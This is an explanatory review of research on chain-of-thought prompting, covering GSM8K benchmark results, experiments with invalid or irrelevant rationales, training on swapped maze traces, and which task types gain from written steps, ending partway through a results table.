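# The limits of chain-of-thought prompting: invalid examples, narrow gains and failures in planning

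## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what was claimed for it

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A large language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. In 2022 researchers at Google found that, without further training, large models solved far more arithmetic word problems when the prompt led them to write their working first. The technique soon became standard, as did certain beliefs about why it worked and where it would work. Researchers tested those beliefs in three studies published between 2022 and 2024 and found them overstated.

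Nearly all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes the tokens through a fixed stack of layers and produces one new token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the network's computation is deterministic, and that any randomness enters when the software picks the next token from the likely candidates. The procedure is the same for working and for answers, so a model that writes forty words of arithmetic before "9" runs it for longer than a model that writes "9" at once.

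### One word problem, three prompts

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated their method with this problem: if a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, how many does it have?

In direct answering, the model must give its answer immediately. The prompt in the illustration starts with a demonstration, which is a solved example placed before the question. In this demonstration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the answer given is 11. The apple question follows, and the model incorrectly answers 27.

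For chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues added the working to the tennis-ball demonstration: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. This working, written by the person who made the prompt, is called the rationale. Given the same apple question, the model now writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. The steps the model writes are called its reasoning trace.

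A third prompt omits the tennis-ball demonstration. It contains only the apple question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the model must decide how to lay out the steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced this version in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and called it zero-shot CoT, where "zero-shot" means without demonstrations. Because no demonstration fixes the form of the answer, they ran the model twice. In the second run, they fed the finished trace back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and read off the number that followed.

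### The result on GSM8K

The benchmark that made the technique famous is GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), introduced it. It holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all, but language models of the time could not. Cobbe and colleagues tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, in this case on solved problems. They estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 80%. That is nearly 20,000 times as many as the 540 billion in Google's PaLM, the largest model Wei and colleagues used.

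Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations with rationales and used them for nearly all their arithmetic benchmarks. Their direct-answering baseline used the same demonstrations without the rationales. Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, was as follows.

| Model and number of parameters | Direct answering | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
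| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The 56.9% narrowly beat the previous best of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on GSM8K's training problems and paired with a second model that ranked its attempts. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting did not depend on one author's phrasing. Two other members of the team wrote their own rationales for the same demonstrations, and on LaMDA, another Google model, the three versions scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, compared with 6.5% for direct answering.

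In an appendix, Wei and colleagues wrote that they expected a large gain when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is flat, meaning that direct answering improves little as models grow. GSM8K meets these conditions. Making PaLM almost seventy times larger raised its score by 13 points with direct answering and by more than 50 with rationales. Tasks that don't meet the conditions showed little or no gain. On a set of one-step problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without rationales, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with them. This is partly because a model at 94% has little room to improve. But that doesn't explain the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where PaLM gained under two points and GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. So the original paper already contained a fair amount of evidence that the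 benefit was uneven.

Kojima and colleagues then tested chain-of-thought prompting without demonstrations. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight demonstrations with rationales raised it to 48.7%, so on these figures the phrase alone gave about four fifths of the improvement over direct answering. Wei and colleagues reported 46.9% for the same model and demonstrations, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

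The wording of the phrase affected accuracy. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy without demonstrations was 17.7% when the model answered directly and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step". It was 57.5% with "Let's think", 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", and 18.7% when the model was told to give steps that reach an incorrect answer. Telling the model to reason helped by widely varying amounts, while the other phrases left accuracy near or below the baseline.

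Some of the other gains in the same paper should be read with caution. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several inferences, the gain disappeared when Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that extracts the answer. With the original phrase, direct answering scored 12.7% and zero-shot CoT 54.8%. With the new one, they scored 54.3% and 52.3%. The 12.7% is far worse than guessing, apparently because the model failed to produce a readable yes or no. On GSM8K, the gain remained after the same change, with direct answering at 12.5% and zero-shot CoT at 40.5%. The paper reported no gain on commonsense tasks.

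### Why written steps could help

There is a mechanical reason to expect some benefit from writing out intermediate steps. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They can solve a long problem only by leaving results on the board for the next interval. A language model is in much the same position. Its text grows by the rule S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the network and ⊕ means "append". Each application of M runs through the same fixed number of layers, however hard the problem, and only the text carries anything new into the next round.

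In the apple problem, a network that answers directly must subtract 20 and add 6 within the pass that produces the answer. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", a later pass only has to compute 3 + 6.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence when it answers directly, and that writing T tokens first raises the limit to T. They trained small transformers on problems such as composing permutations, which amounts to tracking objects through a series of shuffles. Models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models with few layers succeeded when they could write intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps growing only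 with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while a number growing in proportion to the length lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine. Under standard conjectures, transformers that answer directly cannot do this.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since shown that allowing slightly more steps always lets transformers solve new problems. Let CoT(r(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide in roughly r(n) written steps on inputs of length n. Then for any reasonable r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, however small, CoT(r(n)) is strictly contained in CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

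These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that a prompt makes a model use them. They also concern inputs of growing length, whereas a GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps. For ordinary word problems, experiments are better evidence. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%, so writing out the steps helped even a model trained on thousands of examples.

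Wei and colleagues also tried to separate the written content from its side effects. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. This gave it extra passes through the network without recording any intermediate results. In another variant, the rationale came after the answer, too late to help produce it. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.4% with the dots and 6.1% with the late rationale, against 6.5% for direct answering and 14.3% with steps written before the answer. This is what one would expect if the text works by carrying results forward. The dots are the weaker half of the evidence, because nobody had trained LaMDA to use them. A useful trace also doesn't have to be a complete record of the computation. Levy and colleagues stress that a pass may compute a good deal that the model never writes down.

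### Three claims that travelled together

The GSM8K result was real, but readers concluded more from it than it supported. People made at least three claims, often in the same sentence.

One claim is that demonstrations teach the model how to reason. Wei and colleagues encouraged this interpretation when they wrote that their work showed how models "can learn via a few examples". The mechanism just described does not require this. A demonstration might only get the model to start writing, using a skill it already learned in training, and Kojima and colleagues' results suggest this. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested the claim in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by replacing the rationales with steps that did not logically lead to the answer.

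Another claim is that written steps help on any task that needs thought. Wei and colleagues suggested that the method could apply, in principle, to "any task that humans can solve via language". An arithmetic benchmark cannot settle whether that is true, and their own CommonsenseQA figures gave readers reason for doubt. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) thought many readers of the literature held this belief. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, they tested it by comparing written steps with direct answering on 20 datasets and 14 models.

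The last claim is that a procedure shown in a demonstration transfers to new and larger problems. Wei and colleagues did have direct evidence for this, from a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. Their demonstrations used two-word names. The largest PaLM solved almost all two-word cases, 94.8% of three-word cases and 63.0% of four-word cases, while direct answering failed on the longer names. They took this as generalization to greater length, and it is, but accuracy fell by more than thirty points between three words and four. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested the claim on block-stacking puzzles, with taller stacks and more general starting positions than simple demonstrations cover.

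Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, writing out steps might help on every kind of task even if the demonstrations teach the model nothing, or a model might learn a procedure from a prompt and still make a mistake on the twentieth step.

### Prompted models and reasoning models

In the experiments of Wei and Kojima, the prompt got the model to write steps, either by giving it a handful of human rationales to imitate or by adding a single phrase. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long reasoning trace before answering, whatever the prompt looks like. The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that traces ending in correct answers become more likely. Levy and colleagues observe that when training rewards only the final answer, the only constraint on the trace is that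 it help produce that answer.

The line between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering can be blurry. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems, because their developers had included a lot of step-by-step reasoning in the later stages of training. Researchers who want direct answers from such models have to ask for them, for instance with an instruction to "immediately generate the answer".

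Some models now let the user switch the reasoning trace on or off. Comparing the same model with the trace on and off differs from the comparison Wei and colleagues made. Training may have shaped the model's behaviour in both settings, and with the trace off, the model can still work through a problem in its visible reply unless the user tells it not to.

The older results therefore have to be read differently for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues studied what demonstrations contribute, but a reasoning model starts writing out steps without any. Sprague and colleagues asked which tasks gain from steps. That question still makes sense for a trained trace, but their figures for prompted steps do not answer it. Conversely, a reasoning model's success would not settle the question Stechly and colleagues studied. A model that solves a tall stack of blocks may be using a procedure it acquired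 in training, so its success would not be evidence that a prompt can teach a model that procedure.

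## What the demonstrations contribute when their reasoning is wrong

Wang and colleagues rewrote the rationales in the usual GSM8K prompt so that hardly any step made sense, but left the final answers correct. Accuracy fell by nine points but stayed far above that of direct answering. We would expect a larger drop if the demonstrations taught the model how to reason.

### Leah's chocolates

In one of the eight demonstrations in the prompt, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. Together they eat 35, and the question is how many remain. The valid rationale is that they started with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates, so 74 − 35 = 39 remain.

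The invalid rationale opens with the same facts, then calculates that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. In another demonstration, 3 cars are in a car park and 2 more arrive, and the invalid rationale multiplies 3 × 2 = 6 and subtracts 1 to get 5. Wang and colleagues wrote these rationales by hand and changed them drastically so that little valid reasoning was left for a model to use.

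They tested the prompts on 800 GSM8K problems with text-davinci-002, a version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Direct answering scored 15.4%, valid demonstrations 48.5% and invalid ones 39.5%. The score with invalid demonstrations is 81% of the score with valid ones, and the paper's headline claim of "over 80-90%" uses the same kind of ratio. But the model gets 15.4% without any rationales, so it seems fairer to compare only the improvements over that score. Invalid demonstrations retain 24.1 of the 33.1 points gained with valid ones, or 73%.

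The results were similar on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining several facts. One demonstration asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, king of Gorkha. Its invalid rationale goes from the king to his kingdom, to the kingdom's founder, to a child of the founder. Scores for overlap with the correct answer were 20.6 for direct answering, 45.2 with valid demonstrations and 39.4 with invalid ones. The invalid demonstrations therefore achieved 87% of the valid ones' score and 76% of their gain over direct answering.

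The model did not copy the invalid reasoning in its demonstrations. When it reached the right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own steps were nearly always sound, and its mistakes were of the same types as those it made after valid ones. Valid reasoning in the demonstrations still helps, though less than most people had assumed. On GSM8K, the model answered 134 problems correctly only with the valid prompt and 62 only with the invalid one. If validity made no difference, the split should be roughly even, and one this lopsided would arise by chance less than once in a million times. These counts, which come from Wang and colleagues' own study, are evidence against their conclusion that a systematic difference between the two prompts was unlikely.

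Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% from a GPT-3 model of the same size with zero-shot CoT, about the same score as with the invalid demonstrations here. The two experiments used different samples, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, it fits the idea that invalid demonstrations have much the same effect as "Let's think step by step", and that valid ones add another eight or nine points.

### Relevance and coherence

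Wang and colleagues then looked for the features of a rationale that matter more than validity. They divided each rationale into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the items a model has to go through to reach the answer, which are numbers and equations in arithmetic and names in factual questions. Language templates are the wording around them, such as "So in total they had".

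Either component can be relevant, coherent, both or neither. It is relevant if it is based on the question, so a relevant rationale for Leah's problem uses 32, 42 and 35 and is about chocolates. It is coherent if its parts come in the right order, with no step relying on anything not yet introduced. The invalid rationales are both relevant and coherent, since they start from the right numbers, stay on the subject and proceed in order.

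To test each property, Wang and colleagues damaged the valid rationales in other ways. They shuffled the numbers or the wording to destroy coherence. To destroy relevance, they replaced the numbers 32, 42 and 35 with 19, 31 and 29, or the story about chocolates with one about Patricia growing her hair to donate it.

| Rationales in the demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy, text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|
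| Valid | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1 |
| None (direct answering) | 15.4 |
| Irrelevant numbers and wording | 11.0 |

Wholly irrelevant rationales were worse than no rationales. In 15 of the 20 traces that Wang and colleagues inspected from this condition, the model wrote about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The model therefore copied the mismatch between question and working from the demonstrations, although it had not copied the invalid logic.

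This comparison is flawed because replacing the numbers also changed the final answers. Leah's demonstration now ends in 21, which is wrong. The two conditions with irrelevant numbers therefore combine irrelevant steps with incorrect answers, while the invalid rationales always ended in the correct answer. The incorrect answers may explain some of the gap between 39.5% and 11.0%.

Relevance here means how well a rationale fits its own question, which can be quite different from the problem the model has to solve. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models GSM8K problems after demonstrations from other tasks, such as questions about sports or coin flips. The models still did arithmetic. Some of these prompts worked nearly as well as GSM8K's own demonstrations and clearly better than zero-shot CoT.

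### Skills the model already had

Wang and colleagues concluded that models had learned to reason in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that the demonstrations mainly "elicit such reasoning skills". The demonstrations show what the output should look like, and the model supplies the reasoning. This conclusion applied to the tasks they tested. They left open whether models can learn to reason from a prompt, and recommended testing this question on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

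Results from other models support this reading. Invalid demonstrations kept 76% of the gain on GSM8K with PaLM and 92% with text-davinci-003, a stronger successor to text-davinci-002. No change to the demonstrations mattered with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions. It had already been trained on thousands of examples of written-out reasoning, so it didn't need eight more in the prompt. Its accuracy was 63.8% with valid demonstrations, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with wholly irrelevant ones.

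The experiment had limitations. Wang and colleagues left out symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of words, because every step in those tasks has the same wording, which leaves little to shuffle. They used only eight demonstrations for arithmetic and four for Bamboogle. Each invalid rationale still ended in the right answer, so the prompts contained only correct pairs of question and answer.

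Yang and colleagues tested newer open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with two types of corrupted prompt. The first type kept the answers correct but corrupted the rationales. For GSM8K, they swapped plus with minus and times with divide. For a set of questions about dates, they moved the dates by 30 days. For Coin Flip, a symbolic task about whether a coin is still heads up, they changed "flipped" to "not flipped". The second type kept the rationales intact but made the answers wrong.

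With four or five demonstrations, neither corrupted rationales nor wrong answers made much difference. With 40, corrupted rationales cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and on date questions, while Coin Flip stayed fairly stable. Wrong answers did the most harm on Coin Flip, where models began to give the opposite of the correct yes or no. Yang and colleagues infer that a model relies on what it learned in pretraining when it sees few demonstrations, and increasingly on the prompt as more are added.

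This is a serious limit on the original finding, but the two experiments corrupted the rationales differently. In one, the errors in the rationales about Leah and the cars are unrelated. The other swapped plus and minus in every demonstration, and 40 examples may be enough for a model to learn that rule. If so, the drop in accuracy is evidence that demonstrations can teach a procedure, in this case a bad one. Testing 40 rationales with unrelated errors would separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of consistent errors.

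The correct answer lines may also influence the model's answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to the same problem they had to answer and corrupted parts of them. In a model with 3 billion parameters, corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, and by 4 points when Garcia had removed that line. When correct working ended in a wrong answer line, models of around 7 billion parameters mostly gave the wrong answer, while a model with 32 billion parameters did so about 1% of the time.

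By analogy, Wang's invalid demonstrations may have done little harm because their last lines were right. But the analogy is loose, since copying an answer helps a model only when the answer is to its own problem, not to a demonstration problem such as Leah's. Yang's results also count against this explanation, because wrong answers in four or five demonstrations hardly mattered.

### Demonstrations that are correct and still do harm

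Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant quantities to the questions in arithmetic demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. The rationales and answers remained correct, but accuracy on ordinary problems could still fall substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

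Even well-chosen demonstrations seem to hurt the performance of reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The demonstrations were reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, on the problems most similar to the one being tested. On AIME, one demonstration lowered scores by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA, scores fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. Some of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the style of the demonstrations matched their training data.

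The team found that the model sometimes mistook a similar problem for the same one and copied the demonstration's steps, and sometimes missed a method that would have carried over. They got better results by having the model compare the two problems, extract a general strategy from the demonstration, and then solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, from 34% to 48%. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

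Unmodified demonstrations no longer help these reasoning models, as one would expect if the main role of demonstrations was to elicit steps. A reasoning model writes steps anyway, and the remaining effect of a demonstration is to bias the model towards the solution it shows. The models tested were small by 2026 standards, and the result may not hold for the largest ones.

### Training on the wrong steps

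Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a few bad examples cannot undo what the model knows. Training is a harder test because it does change them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, so the models had no earlier skills to elicit.

The reasoning traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always explores the cell n with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the cells A\* added to its list and explored, and the correct path. Because these traces follow fixed rules, a program can check every line of a trace that the model writes.

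Valmeekam and colleagues then made a second training set by swapping traces between mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of an unrelated maze. They trained on 500,000 examples and tested on 1,000 mazes of each type. On mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces no loops, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, models trained on correct traces 79.9%, and models trained on swapped traces 83.3%. With a different set of training mazes, which allowed loops, models trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and those trained on swapped traces 89.1%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was a valid search of the maze they were given.

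Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found something similar in pretrained models. They had a model with 4 billion parameters attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 attempts with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned other models on one group or the other. Averaged over mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct attempts, and 94.7% of their improvement.

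The incorrect attempts in this study are much less flawed than swapped traces, since one arithmetic slip can spoil the answer to an otherwise well-organized and relevant solution. Yu and colleagues argue that the models learned habits such as breaking up a problem and continuing through a long derivation. They found that models trained on incorrect attempts improved even on the training problems themselves, where copying the attempts would have made them worse. They also found that training on problems a model could already solve helped about as much as training on a random selection. Their argument applies Wang and colleagues' idea of elicitation to fine-tuning instead of prompting.

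By contrast, incorrect solutions lowered accuracy in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, on solutions to GSM8K problems. When half of the solutions led to wrong answers, average accuracy over six test sets fell from 32.6% to 20.6% with short solutions and from 42.0% to 29.2% with longer ones. Training on answers alone gave 7.2%, so the half-incorrect sets kept 53% and 63% of the gain over answer-only training, respectively.

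Prasad and colleagues attribute the loss to inconsistency. They counted the parameters they had to adjust for the model to reach a fixed accuracy on its training problems. For short solutions, the count rose from about 4 million to 2.7 billion when half of the solutions were wrong, as though the model had to store contradictory examples one by one. The maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues offer some support. Accuracy dropped when they swapped only some of the traces, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

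But mixing can't be the whole explanation. When Yu and colleagues added five times as many incorrect attempts to 512 correct ones, average accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4%. One difference is that they were adding examples to a very small set, while half of the examples in Prasad's mixed sets were wrong. Yu's attempts were also longer, averaging over 1,300 tokens compared with about 90 or 220 for Prasad's solutions, and a single mistake spoils a larger share of a short solution. The models also differed in prior knowledge. Prasad and colleagues did not report training on wrong solutions only, so it is hard to tell whether the mixture or the errors themselves caused the damage.

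Irrelevant steps ruined Wang's prompts but did no harm in the mazes. A likely reason is that training on half a million examples can adjust the model so that its path depends on the maze and not on the trace, whereas eight demonstrations in a prompt don't change the model. Yet irrelevant steps can do harm in training too. When Prasad and colleagues inserted eight steps from other problems into each short solution, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.0% to 23.0%. Unlike a swapped maze trace, which contains nothing useful, these solutions still contained the useful steps, scattered among irrelevant ones, and the model had to learn to produce both and tell them apart.

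### Whether a trace is a record of thought

If a model can do well after writing a search of the wrong maze, a fluent trace is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Models learn from human writing, so their traces will resemble human working whether or not the traces serve the same purpose. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it does little to keep the steps valid. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1 writing "aha" partway through a problem. A person who says this has just changed their mind, but for the model the only change is that its text is one token longer.

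The best evidence for their view comes from an experiment in which Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with reinforcement learning. In the models trained on correct traces from mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The improvement in answers was therefore not a sign that the written reasoning had improved.

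The "aha" example is less convincing, because writing "23 − 20 = 3" also adds only tokens, yet later steps can use the result they contain. The argument depends on whether the model uses what it has written, and this can differ between models. Wang and colleagues checked 20 traces by hand for each type of prompt, and every correct intermediate result came with a correct statement of the step. Experiments with small maze models show that training can separate a trace's meaning from its usefulness, but not how often this happens in large models first trained on human text.

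Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some traces may be interpretable, but think users cannot rely on this. They cite an experiment by members of their group in which participants could not check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made participants more likely to trust the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues advise verifying the answer itself, which is sensible when users can check it but doesn't help when they have only the trace.

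## Which tasks gain from written steps, and why

Written steps raise accuracy greatly on mathematics and other problems that a program could solve, but by only a point or two on most other tasks. Sprague and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 from published results and their own experiments. The conclusion fits the prompted models of that time well, but it fits reasoning models less well because they also gain on questions that only require recalling a fact.

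The conclusion depends on a distinction between symbolic and non-symbolic tasks. A task is symbolic if it maps naturally onto a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 maps onto arithmetic. One non-symbolic example is a CommonsenseQA question that asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could force it into logic or a physics simulation, but there is no obvious way to do it. Other tasks lie in between, such as the murder mysteries in MuSR, a set of puzzles told as stories. The murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and an opportunity, but working out who had them takes common sense.

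### Published results and new experiments

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering, and found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.1 with direct answering and 56.8 with written steps. They did not count this 0.7-point gain as a success for written steps, because a model that writes steps does more computation, and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

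Some papers reported large gains outside these three categories. Sprague and colleagues attributed most of the ten largest to symbolic work within the task, such as counting paces in a navigation puzzle. Their explanation is less convincing for a set of legal arguments, where they say only that the task needs "substantial reasoning ability". That description is loose enough to cover almost any exception, so their own experiments are better evidence.

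These experiments compared zero-shot CoT with direct answering on 20 datasets and 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Soft reasoning" here covers questions in everyday language that require more than a simple inference.

| Category | Direct answering (%) | Zero-shot CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
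| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

The mathematics row understates the effect because it includes GPQA, on which every model scored between 18% and 29% with either prompt, about the same as guessing. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% with written steps.

The gains in the last three rows are small, but not all of them are noise. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 pairs of model and dataset from these categories and found a significant gain in 59, after correcting for the number of tests. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two sets of exam questions that include a lot of mathematics. Another 10 were on StrategyQA, which was designed to reward breaking a question into steps, and 6 were on MuSR. GPT-4o gained nothing on StrategyQA but rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on MuSR's murder mysteries.

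Adding demonstrations rarely changed which datasets benefited from written steps. The exception was a MuSR task about assigning people to teams. Without a demonstration, steps did not help Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 66.8% with direct answering and 65.2% with zero-shot CoT. With one demonstration, it scored 63.6% with direct answering and 89.2% with CoT. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step of the puzzle is complicated to describe and clearer in an example. If so, the demonstration gave the model information about the task, beyond getting it to write steps.

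Some of the small gains may not come from the steps. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. The justification came too late to affect the answer, but accuracy on general reasoning and knowledge tests still typically rose by up to three points, about the size of the gains in the bottom rows of the table. This effect is far too small to explain the result on GSM8K, where the same instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 11.5% to 13.7%.

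Other problems could hide a real benefit from written steps. If a model has memorized the answers to a well-known test, direct answering will look better than it should. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge this risk and included newer datasets and small models to reduce it. Some tests were also too easy to show an improvement. GPT-4o scored 98.1% with direct answering on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers also did little testing on planning actions, where they thought others had already debated the value of written steps at length.

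### The equals sign

MMLU covers many subjects, so an average gain on it could come from any of them. To locate the gain, Sprague and colleagues first trained a classifier on the words of questions and traces, which led them to notice the equals sign. They then split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, and this split predicted the gain as well as the classifier did.

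GPT-4o scored 4.2 points higher on MMLU when it wrote out its steps. Questions with an equals sign, which made up a tenth of the total, contributed 2.4 of those points, and the rest contributed 1.8. The gain was therefore about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the others.

Questions with an equals sign accounted for a median of about 62% of the gain on MMLU across the 14 models. The share was 10% for Llama 2 7B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, so the paper's best-known figure, as much as 95%, is close to the top of the range. On MMLU Pro, which has more mathematics, the median was 89%.

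Sorting questions by the model's own output could also exaggerate the contrast. A model is more likely to write an equation when it has found a way to answer the question, so the group with equals signs may contain a disproportionate number of successes. Questions for which the model failed to set up the calculation, or wrote it out in words, go into the other group. The test therefore describes where gains occurred, but a user can't apply it in advance to identify which questions need steps. Sorting by the question alone, or by another model's response, would avoid the problem.

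MMLU's subject labels are a partial check on this bias because they do not depend on what the model writes. With written steps, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics and from 39.6% to 71.5% on high-school mathematics. On MMLU Pro, business was among the subjects that improved most, and Sprague and colleagues found that its questions often involve calculations about money. So the bias probably affects the exact shares more than the overall pattern.

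### Writing the program and running it

Solving a word problem means turning the question into equations, code or logic (formalization) and then working out the result (execution). Sprague and colleagues used five set-ups to separate the two. In one of their problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the true number is 48 / 1.2 = 40.

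In direct answering, the model has to write "40" at once. With chain-of-thought prompting, it might write that 48 is 120% of the true number, divide by 1.2, and then answer. In the other three set-ups, the model first writes a short Python program that stores 48 and 0.20 as variables and calculates 48 / (1 + 0.20). Depending on the set-up, it then states the answer immediately, works through the program line by line in text, or has an interpreter run it.

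The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the four models. GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

| Set-up | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K-Hard, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.1 | 32.8 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| Chain of thought | 86.4 | 94.2 | 32.4 | 52.2 |
| Program, then immediate answer | 19.6 | 39.3 | 5.5 | 17.4 |
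| Program, then written steps | 78.7 | 92.0 | 32.4 | 51.5 |
| Program, run by interpreter | 80.3 | 90.5 | 57.9 | 70.4 |

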